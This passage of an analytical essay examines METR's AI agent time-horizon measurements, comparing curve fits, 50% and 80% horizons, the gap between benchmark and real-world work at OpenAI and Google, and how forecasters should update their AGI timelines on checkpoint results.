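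The longest estimate is about 75 times the shortest, or more than six doublings. The curves agree fairly well in the middle, where METR has data, and diverge towards the ends. Hamilton (2026) fitted logistic and Weibull curves to METR's results and found that each was the better fit for seven language models. He estimates that telling the two curves apart at a failure rate of about one task in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

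A 99% horizon may not exist. The standard logistic curve approaches perfect success as tasks get shorter, but a real agent might fail one trivial task in a hundred because of a misread instruction or a faulty tool, and so never get above 99% at any length. Research on how often people make mistakes on trivial tasks prompted METR to test a version of the curve with a ceiling of 99.5%.

The 20-second figure is also hard to reconcile with treating a task as a chain of steps. Twelve hours contain 2,160 stretches of 20 seconds. If an agent had a separate 1% chance of ruining the task in each one, it would succeed less than once in a billion attempts. To succeed half the time, it must either recover from most errors or make them mainly on particular tasks.

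### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant hazard. Hamilton's analysis had persuaded him, as he explained in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The Weibull curve adds one number, *κ*, to Ord's formula:

$$S(t)=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

The hazard is constant when *κ* is 1, appears to fall as the task goes on when *κ* is below 1, and appears to rise when *κ* is above 1. Hamilton estimated *κ* at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people.

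At a *κ* of 0.6, an agent succeeds at 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. On tasks shorter than that horizon it does worse than under a constant hazard, succeeding 95% of the time instead of 99% at a seventieth of the length. Its 80% horizon is less than a sixth of its 50% horizon. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull curve to the logistic because he found it more plausible in advance, but he called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

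An agent's risk of failure per hour can seem to fall as tasks get longer, even if it is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent would succeed at 50% of three-hour tasks, 39% of six-hour tasks and 30% of twelve-hour tasks. If every task had the same half-life of three hours, those rates would be 50%, 25% and 6%. The risk seems to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones. The 80% horizon in this invented example is 40 minutes, so the 50% horizon is 4.5 times as long.

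Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) worked out when it applies. If a logistic curve has a ratio above four, the risk within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and no amount of extra data on the curve would settle which. A ratio below four is possible only if the risk rises. Nearly all the leading models in the table above have ratios above four, so their curves can't show how the risk changes within a task.

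Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard is constant or rises during a task. If it is constant, two runs of a two-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a similar four-hour task, so the chance that both runs succeed should equal the chance of succeeding at the four-hour task. If the hazard rises, the four-hour task is riskier, so an agent will succeed in both two-hour runs more often than it succeeds at the four-hour task.

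Zhao applied this test to METR's public results. For the leading models on TH1.1, two runs of a task both succeeded about as often as a single run of a task 1.4 times as long, which suggests a rising risk. None of the main analyses showed a falling risk. On the older suite, the estimates for all five leading models pointed clearly to a rising risk, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. On TH1.1, the evidence for a rising risk disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

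The test assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that a four-hour task resembles a two-hour task that continues. Neither assumption can be verified from METR's data. A "rising risk" could also mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time. Zhao's paper is a recent preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao reports having checked it. Its negative result, that METR's curves do not establish that agents become safer as they work, is more secure. To find out whether they do, someone would have to give agents the same task at several lengths and run each version repeatedly.

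Much of what looks like unreliability is variation between tasks. On two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. That length is only about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be about seven times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the 50% horizon were five times the 80% horizon.

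### Marcus's objection and METR's reply

Marcus argued in May 2026 that reliability is the central problem with generative AI, and that a graph based on only 50% success does not address it at all. Without data at 95% or 99%, he said, nobody knows whether the curves at those rates will keep rising. METR, however, says on its results page that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so it expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. In METR's first paper, the doubling times were 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%. Even Witkin, who rejects most uses of the graph, accepts that the two rates of improvement are similar.

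Newer results support METR's reply over periods of a year or more. In the nearly 14 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon grew about twelvefold, doubling every 3.8 months, and the 50% horizon grew at least sixteenfold, doubling every 3.4 months or less. The comparison mixes two task suites, but it shows no sign that the 80% trend has stalled.

Over shorter periods, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at different rates. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months apart in 2025, the 50% horizon roughly tripled while the 80% horizon grew by about a third. The 80% horizon then grew nearly sevenfold between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. A forecaster who extrapolated either rate from six months of data would have been badly wrong.

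Neither comparison tests METR's expectation about 99%. Trends at different success rates are parallel only if the slope of the curve stays the same, and small changes in slope greatly change the 99% horizon. On the standard curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 99% horizon of about 38 seconds and Opus 4.6 would have one of only 20 seconds, despite a 50% horizon 12 times longer. If Opus 4.6 had passed every run under 15 minutes, its 99% horizon would have been about six times longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The data are therefore compatible with either rapid progress or no progress at 99%, so they don't refute this part of Marcus's objection.

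However, his claim that the graph shows nothing about reliability goes too far. If an agent's 80% horizon grows twelvefold, the agent has become more reliable, because it now succeeds four times in five on tasks it used to fail more often than not. People don't reach 99% on these tasks either, since METR's contractors often failed them. The comparison with people matters for AGI, but a customer deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised may need a higher success rate than either people or agents achieve.

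### When a 50% success rate is useful

Suppose a person would take *H* hours to do a task, and an agent's attempt and the check on it together cost as much as *C* hours of that person's work. If the person does the task whenever the agent fails, trying the agent first saves money when

$$C < pH.$$

At a 50% success rate, a 12-hour task is worth giving to an agent if the attempt and the check together cost less than six hours of a person's labor. This condition is easy to meet when a program can check the answer, as with a computer-readable proof or software with thorough tests. It is much harder to meet with a legal argument or research plan, where a careful check may take nearly as long as doing the work.

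When results are easy to check, users can also run an agent many times and keep a success. Five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would include at least one success 97% of the time. But an agent can also average 50% by always solving a third of the tasks, never solving another third and having even odds on the rest. Five attempts would then solve about 66% of the tasks, and unlimited attempts would solve two-thirds. Extra attempts are most useful when the agent's results on the same task vary from run to run.

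*Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used Ord's original model to argue that cheaper agents would barely extend the range of tasks worth automating. With a constant hazard, the number of attempts per success doubles with each extra horizon length. A task ten times the 50% horizon would take about 1,000 attempts on average, while a person's cost would rise only tenfold. The logistic curve with a ratio of ten gives a 20% success rate at that length, or an average of five attempts if runs were independent. The post's conclusion therefore depends on a model that Ord has withdrawn, though more attempts would not help with tasks the agent never solves.

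Low success rates are least useful when mistakes are hard to spot. If a check misses one failure in ten, about one accepted result in 11 is faulty at a 50% success rate, and one in 41 at 80%. Errors also build up when an agent must complete several tasks in a row without help. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task has an 11% chance of completing ten in a row, compared with 90% for an agent with a 99% chance on each. Research agents at AI companies are still well below 99%. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its own agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks.

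### Using 50% and 80% together

The 80% horizon should be the main checkpoint. An 80% success rate is closer to dependable work than 50%, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has already forecast this horizon, and the AI Futures Project used it to define the requirement for an automated coder. The 50% horizon should be reported alongside it because that estimate depends less on a few failures, provided the suite has long enough tasks. A 99% horizon should not be a checkpoint until someone builds a suite that can measure it.

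With a ratio of five or six, the work-week checkpoint at the end of 2027 corresponds to a 50% horizon of 200 to 240 hours. A single model with a ratio of four or ten would be within the range already seen. If two leading models in a row had ratios outside that range on the same suite, that would be worth explaining.

If the 50% horizon keeps growing while the 80% horizon stalls, agents are solving harder tasks without becoming more dependable on easier ones. Evaluators should first refit the curve without the failures on very short tasks, since those alone could have caused much of the gap between Opus 4.6's two horizons. If the gap remains, forecasts of unsupervised work should move later, even though agents would still be getting more useful for work that is easy to check. Such a split would take time to confirm, because if the 50% horizon doubled every four months and the 80% horizon every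 seven, the ratio between them would take 19 months to grow fourfold.

If the 80% horizon grows while the 50% horizon stalls, the most likely cause is a shortage of long tasks, as on TH1.1 above 16 hours. On a suite with enough long tasks, the same pattern would mean that agents were making fewer mistakes on familiar work but had reached a class of tasks they could not do at all. Repeated runs would help confirm this by showing more long tasks that agents fail every time.

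## Allowing for messy real work

AI agents do much worse on real work than METR's benchmark trend suggests. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI reach an 80% success rate only on research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, while the benchmark trend implies nearly nine hours. There is much less evidence that agents are improving more slowly on real work. Slower improvement would change the forecast far more than a constant gap would. At the recent rate of improvement, even a hundredfold gap would delay a given level of ability by little more than two years.

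### A constant gap or a growing one

Messiness here means the features of real work that benchmark tasks mostly lack, such as unclear goals, other people, missing context and results that no program can score. Suppose it divides every horizon by the same factor *g*. The horizon on messy work then follows the benchmark trend with a fixed delay, where *D* is the doubling time:

$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2 g$$

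| Gap between benchmark and real work | Doublings needed to close it | Delay at 4 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months | Delay at 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months | 19 months |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months | 3.3 years |
| 33 times | 5.0 | 20 months | 35 months | 5 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 27 months | 3.9 years | 6.6 years |

Naam, one of the strongest critics of horizon forecasts, makes the same point about his own figures. About seven doublings make up a hundredfold difference, so his case depends mainly on whether real-world horizons are growing as fast as the benchmark's.

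If they are not, the gap keeps widening. If the benchmark horizon doubled every four months and the horizon on real work every twelve, the gap would quadruple each year, so a 33-fold gap would become about 130-fold after one year and over 500-fold after two. The dates below show when agents would reach a horizon of one work-week at 80% success on real tasks, starting from a horizon of 16 minutes in mid-October 2026.

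| Doubling time on real work | Doublings needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7.2 | March 2029 |
| 7 months | 7.2 | about the start of 2031 |
| 12 months | 7.2 | about the start of 2034 |

On the four-month path, the benchmark's own 80% horizon reaches a work-week in July 2027. The date in the first row is 20 months later, which is the delay expected from a constant 33-fold gap.

Showing whether the gap is constant or growing takes at least two measurements, made in the same way at different dates, but most of the evidence on messy work comes from only one date.

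*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more basic objection to talking about gaps at all, which is that benchmark results may only rank models. A higher score suggests that one model is better than another, but a small increase in score could reflect a huge gain in ability or a tiny one. The objection applies less to hours of human work than to points on an index, because hours mean something outside the benchmark. But it does apply to estimates that convert index points into hours, which is how Naam gets the benchmark side of his comparison.

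### METR's messiness scores

Kwa and colleagues were the first to try to separate the two possibilities, in METR's original 2025 paper. They listed 16 features that make real tasks systematically harder than their test tasks, such as a limited resource, an environment that changes while the agent is working, or a penalty for a single mistake. They then gave each test task one point for every feature it had, leaving out tasks that take a person less than a minute.

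The average messiness score was about 3 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The tasks therefore varied in messiness, but only within the lower half of the scale.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. But agents improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, so the results are consistent with a constant gap in performance between the two.

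The paper's results are limited evidence about today's models, because the most capable model in it was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Since then, companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as Newsroom America points out in its account of METR's November update. Models could therefore have improved faster on tidy tasks than on messy ones since the paper came out.

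### Witkin's criticism of the tasks

Witkin, by contrast, argues that the paper's main result should have been that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, since METR itself says these tasks are closer to real work. He also argues that the graph would have attracted far less attention if the paper had led with this result.

He is right that many people took the horizon on the graph as a description of ordinary software work, and that the messier half of the tasks would have given them a more sober picture. But a low success rate in early 2025 is only evidence of how large the gap was then. It doesn't show that agents were improving more slowly on messier tasks, and the paper found no sign that they were. If the messier tasks also take longer, their low success rate may partly reflect their length.

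Witkin's other objections concern HCAST, the collection of software tasks that supplied 97 of the original 170. About 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families METR used. Of these, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. He argues that if models had memorized some solutions and not others, nobody could tell how much of their success was real ability.

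Memorization was not a large problem for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon fell by less than one doubling when METR left out the public tasks. It would distort the growth rate only if newer models had memorized more than older ones. That is possible, but the extra memorization would have to add many doublings to account for the trend.

The human times may also be inaccurate. According to Witkin, METR based the times for the 97 HCAST tasks on 286 successful attempts, about three per task, and recruited participants mainly through its staff's professional contacts. But a bias that affected tasks of every length equally would leave the doubling time unchanged.

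Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the graph's authors has publicly explained why he thinks its central findings withstand criticism of the method. The best reply to that criticism would be evidence of similar growth on tasks that METR did not choose, timed by people it did not recruit. OpenAI's internal records come closest to providing that evidence.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

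Every task in METR's original suite had automatic scoring, and METR has since compared such scores with human judgment in two studies of software.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the human-written tests in about 38% of cases. METR's reviewers then assessed the work as a whole, including code quality, documentation and the model's own tests, and found none of it ready to merge into the projects. METR estimated that even the code that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have taken for the whole task.

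In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed nearly 300 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The solutions came from several models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. The merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

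The merge rate also rose more slowly than the automatic score, by nearly 10 percentage points a year, although METR considered this result only suggestive. A constant discount would produce the same pattern, so the result does not show that the discount is growing. If maintainers always accepted half of the code that passed, a 30-point rise in the automatic score, from 40% to 70%, would raise the merge rate by only 15 points, from 20% to 35%.

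The agents in the merge study also could not revise their code after a review, as human contributors normally can. Some of the rejected solutions might have needed only a small correction. Both studies are therefore good evidence that automatic scores overstate how much usable work agents produce in one attempt, but neither gives a reliable doubling time for usable work.

### Tasks that depend on judgment

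Software can at least be checked with tests. For its November 2026 update, METR added tasks where success depends on judgment, alongside the longer tasks of TH2. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks relevant to automating AI research.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR researchers then scored. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America, which relays these ratings from MIT Technology Review, also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a design could meet a minimum standard and still not be worth using. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

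Moving from clearly below a standard to slightly above it within a year is real progress, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Models also do worse than people on other tests of judgment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared the answers with experienced researchers' preferences. They kept only the 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the standard error on the model's score is about five points, so the score is clearly below the human level but not far above chance.

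In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of a human expert. If those analyses are right, AI's judgment is improving at least as fast as its coding, though models still lag on many tests of judgment.

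Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is some evidence for the opposite view. It finds an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that tasks whose results are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. It finds no comparable acceleration on a fourth measure, where models work without external tools, but that measure has only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. Even if the warning is correct, progress on messy work could have continued at its old pace.

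METR has also tested open-ended research whose result a program can measure. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human contributors spend about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, on each 1% improvement, mostly on ideas that fail. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, AI was cheaper than human labor only up to a budget of $3,300 at best. This suggests that open-ended work is difficult for agents even when it is easy to score. It also shows how quickly an ability can go from nothing to something useful, which a doubling time can't describe because doubling zero still gives zero.

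### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe real work directly, because their researchers give agents thousands of tasks. OpenAI reported its results through October in *The jagged frontier*, the November 2026 edition of its research acceleration report.

| Human time for the task | Success rate, March 2026 | Success rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
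| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates apply to tasks that agents complete on their own. Both are far below what the benchmark trend implies, since Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43%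 for research infrastructure.

With differences this large, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. Suppose staff give agents only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs and writing code for running models, with the success rates above. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, the average success rate rises from 36% to 52%. OpenAI acknowledged that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the measured improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

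There is some evidence of such a change. OpenAI's September report found that technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates, grew especially quickly between January and August. But it also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would probably lower the average, so the net effect could go either way.

The September report's method has other weaknesses. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, the task lengths were estimates of how long a person would take, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Those tasks probably include some of the messiest work, so even these rates may be too favorable to agents.

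In the six months before the September report, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs one clarification hasn't done the job alone, but it may still save its user most of a day. This helps explain why researchers value agents that so often fail on long tasks. In one internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

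Google has published a similar chart that, according to Naam, puts the 80% horizon for work inside the company at about nine minutes. This is evidence of a large gap, but the chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

### How fast OpenAI's real-world horizon is growing

OpenAI's two length bands allow a rough estimate of its horizons in March and October. The estimate uses the same logistic curve as METR's and represents each band by its geometric midpoint, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one, exactly one doubling apart.

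The curve is a straight line when success is expressed as log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). In March, the log-odds were −1.21 for the shorter band and −1.90 for the longer one, so doubling the task length lowered them by 0.69. The 50% horizon is where the log-odds are zero:

$$2.8 \text{ hours} \times 2^{-1.21/0.69} \approx 50 \text{ minutes}.$$

An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, and reaching it means halving the task length twice more, to about 13 minutes. For October, when doubling the length lowered the log-odds by only 0.46, the same steps give a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

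The 50% horizon therefore doubled in about five months, only slightly slower than the benchmark trend. But the 80% horizon grew by little more than 25% over seven months, a doubling time of about 19 months. At that rate, it would reach a work-week in 2038.

This last result depends almost entirely on the slope. The line is fitted to only two points, so any error in the success rates affects the estimated slope, and the 80% horizon lies far from both points. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. At 37%, it would be under 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in either case.

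Errors of two percentage points in both months could reverse the trend. With 15% in March and 33% in October, the 80% horizon would have more than quadrupled, but with 11% and 37%, it would have fallen by more than half.

Using one slope throughout is more stable, and the curve that best predicted METR's results does this. With a single slope, OpenAI's March and October rates give a very different result for 80%.

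| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate slope for each month | 50 min to 2.2 h | 5 months | 13 to 16 min | 19 months |
| The same slope for both months | 37 min to 2.5 h | 3.5 months | 7 to 28 min | 3.5 months |

With a shared slope, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew about as fast as the benchmark's at both success rates. The 50% horizon would be 5.3 times the 80% horizon, close to the 5.2 that METR's shared slope implies for Opus 4.6. That agreement is reassuring, though a single slope that suits METR's tasks may not suit OpenAI's. If agents have improved more on hard tasks than on easy ones, a shared slope would hide the difference.

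In October, agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, we can conclude without fitting a curve that the task length agents could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in those seven months. That is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown on real work, though it doesn't show how task length changed at high success rates.

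### Naam's argument that the gap is widening

Naam estimates that the benchmark trend implies an 80% horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's 16 minutes and 41 times as long as Google's horizon. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real-world task lengths by a factor of more than 100. He also argues that the gap between the benchmark trend and real-world horizons is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the trend between June and October.

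The 16 minutes already include an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the tools that agents use, so he has not exaggerated the gap by taking the lowest figure available. But the benchmark figure is an estimate based on the Epoch index, because METR has no TH1.1 measurement for the newest models. Using Claude Mythos Preview's measured 3.1 hours instead would reduce the gap to about twelvefold, but it would compare an older model's benchmark result with the newer models OpenAI was using in October.

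Some of the gap also comes from comparing different people. METR's contractors were new to each task, and people who know the work can be much faster. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know its code, a factor of ten would reduce the remaining gap to about threefold, or less than two doublings. Naam also credits *AI 2027* with warning that benchmark and real-world times could differ considerably.

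None of this addresses his claim about growth, which matters more for forecasts. That claim rests mainly on how the 80% horizon changed over four months, when the benchmark trend would imply only about one doubling. The 80% horizon on METR's own suite nearly stalled for longer than that in 2025 before growing quickly again, so a short pause is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, even if the measurement is accurate. OpenAI has results for more length bands than the two used in the calculation above, and success rates on short tasks would give a much more reliable estimate of the 80% horizon.

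At 50% success, the gap appears almost steady. The benchmark path from Opus 4.6, which doubles every four months, gives horizons of about 15 hours in mid-March and 50 hours in mid-October. The gap between these and the horizons from the separate-slope fit is 18-fold in March and 23-fold in October, a difference well within the uncertainty of either number.

Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, where the claims of acceleration are strongest, because it has published less detail than OpenAI. He calls it irresponsible that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. Comparable success rates from Anthropic could support or weaken his case.

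The existing evidence justifies moving forecasts of useful unsupervised work one to two years later, the delay that a 10- to 33-fold gap would cause at four months per doubling. It is too weak to support a doubling time much longer than the benchmark's. A forecaster might still reasonably assign a substantial minority of probability to a widening gap, because judgment tasks lack a measured trend and the 80% results at OpenAI are so uncertain.

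### A checkpoint for work inside the companies

OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks would make a useful second checkpoint. It requires no extrapolation to longer or shorter tasks, and OpenAI has published the starting value. The table projects the rate forward, starting from 35% in mid-October 2026 and using the shared slope from the fit above.

| End of | If the real-world horizon doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
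|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 44% | 40% | 38% |
| 2027 | 81% | 64% | 52% |
| 2028 | 96% | 83% | 66% |

The rates for the end of 2026 are too close together to be informative. By the end of 2027, a result near 80% would mean real-world horizons were keeping pace with the four-month trend, and one near 50% would be good evidence that they were not. The 2028 figures are less useful at the top end because ambiguous or impossible requests may keep any agent from reaching 96%.

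The conditions matter more here than on a benchmark because OpenAI's staff can change what they ask agents to do. OpenAI would need to publish success rates for each kind of work and combine them using the proportions from October 2026, so that a shift towards monitoring could not raise the overall rate. It would also help to keep a sample of October's requests and rerun them with later models. People could then judge the results without knowing which model had produced them. The sample could include work whose outcome the classifier had labelled uncertain.

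## How far an unbroken trend should move generalists

Suppose a generalist gives AGI by the early 2030s a 25% chance, and the best 80% horizon reaches one work-week by the end of 2027. If that result were perfectly measured and directly relevant to AGI, it could justify raising the chance to 47%. Allowing for measurement error lowers that to 37%, and also allowing a 50% chance that benchmark tasks are irrelevant to when AGI arrives lowers it to 31%. These figures depend on illustrative probabilities, which other forecasters can replace with their own. But anyone who still expects AGI to be decades away when horizons reach months needs to explain why.

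### Two questions to answer in advance

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. It is simplest in odds, where a 25% chance is 1 to 3:

$$\frac{P(\text{early}\mid E)}{P(\text{late}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{early})}{P(\text{late})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{early})}{P(E\mid\text{late})}$$

Here *E* is the checkpoint result, "early" means AGI by the end of 2033, and "late" means AGI after 2040 or never. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if AGI comes early divided by its probability if AGI comes late. A ratio of one leaves the forecast unchanged.

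The forecaster supplies the two probabilities in that fraction by answering two questions before anyone knows the result:

- If AGI arrives by the end of 2033, how probable is it that a public model released by 31 December 2027 has an 80% horizon of at least one work-week?
- If AGI arrives only after 2040, or never, how probable is the same result?

Most people find it more natural to say how likely early AGI would be after such a result. But that answer also reflects their starting belief, so nobody can tell from it how much weight they gave the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute has brought the two sides together before, when 22 generalist forecasters and domain experts who disagreed about the danger from AI worked together on forecasts for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

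Suppose a forecaster starts with a 25% chance of early AGI, and thinks a pass at the checkpoint is 80% likely if AGI comes early and 30% likely if it doesn't. A pass would move the odds of early AGI from 1/3 to 1/3 × 0.8/0.3, or about 0.89, which is a 47% chance. A miss would cut the chance to 9%. Before the result, this forecaster gives a pass a 42.5% chance, and the average of 47% and 9%, weighted by the chances of a pass and a miss, is 25%, the starting belief. If the average comes out higher or lower, the forecaster has made a mistake. As *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) puts it, Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update.

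### Measurement error and messy work

The example treats 80% and 30% as the chances that the true horizon keeps doubling every four months, but the forecaster sees only an estimate. With a standard error of one doubling, a model on the four-month path passes the work-week checkpoint 93% of the time, and a model on the seven-month path passes it 23% of the time. If a broken trend means seven-month doubling, the chances of a pass are:

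$$\text{early: } 0.8\times0.93+0.2\times0.23=0.79, \qquad \text{late: } 0.3\times0.93+0.7\times0.23=0.44.$$

The likelihood ratio falls from 2.7 to 1.8, and the forecaster ends at 37%.

Doubt about whether progress on tidy software tasks carries over to messy work weakens the update further. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that this progress has no bearing on when AGI arrives. The probability stays at 25% if it has no bearing and rises to 37% if it does, which averages to 31%.

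| Allowance made | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 25% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 47% | 23% |
| Measurement error | 1.8 | 37% | 17% |
| Measurement error and messy work | 1.4 | 31% | 13% |

The last column is closer to the typical panelist's view, since the expert medians imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Reaching an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 is weaker evidence than reaching the work-week checkpoint, because the seven-month path would often pass it too. It would raise a 25% forecast to 30% when allowing only for measurement error, and to 28% with both allowances.

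Better measurement can't raise the ratio above 2.7 for this forecaster. Even a perfect measurement would show only which path horizons are following, and the forecaster considers the four-month path 2.7 times as probable if AGI is early. To justify a larger revision, the forecaster would need evidence about the link between horizons and AGI.

The two hypotheses also leave out AGI arriving between 2034 and 2040. A forecaster might give 25% to AGI by 2033, 15% to 2034 to 2040, and 60% to later or never, and put the chance of a pass in those three cases at 79%, 60% and 44%. A pass would change the three probabilities to 36%, 16% and 48%. The chance of AGI by 2040 would rise from 40% to 52%, moving the median from some time after 2040 to shortly before it. A published median can therefore move by many years even when no probability changes by more than about 12 points.

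### "We expected growth anyway"

A generalist may object that horizons would grow whether AGI came early or late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by the researchers, gives this objection some support. It reports that both sides of the technical debate expect benchmark scores to keep rising but disagree about whether the gains will carry over to new kinds of problem.

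Someone who holds that view might put the chance of a pass at 95% if AGI is early and 90% if it is late. A pass would then raise a 25% belief in early AGI only to 26%. A miss would lower it to 14%, because this forecaster thinks a miss is twice as likely if AGI is late. This position is consistent if the forecaster wrote down the 90% beforehand.

In the spring survey, the panel's median superforecaster expected an 80% horizon of 3.5 hours at the end of 2026, while the four-month path gives 14 hours. A typical panelist expected much slower growth, and can't say later that an unbroken trend was already part of the forecast. Whether the surprise should affect the AGI date depends on why that date was late. If slow growth in AI's abilities was one of the reasons, that reason has become weaker.

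Zvi says that anyone who made a major update after METR's assessment of Anthropic had previously made a mistake. That is too strict as a general rule, because results given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten even when the forecaster has made no mistake. The criticism is fairer when the forecaster had ignored evidence that was available earlier.

### A narrow range of tasks

Horizons cover only some kinds of work, mostly in software. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review says the main question is how far progress on tasks a program can check carries over to work where success is harder to measure. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same account, was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

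This is a good reason to lower the ratio, but not to one. Companies also use software engineering and machine learning to improve their models, so agents that are good only at this work could still bring AGI closer by helping researchers build models that are good at other things. To justify a ratio near one, a generalist has to believe both that skill at software doesn't carry over to other work and that faster AI research won't produce models that are good at that other work.

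Agents can be valuable for research well before they can do all of it. OpenAI asked its researchers, in two separate questions, how much of their team's computing power and how much of its headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of computing power and 40% of headcount. The same agents failed more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks when they worked alone.

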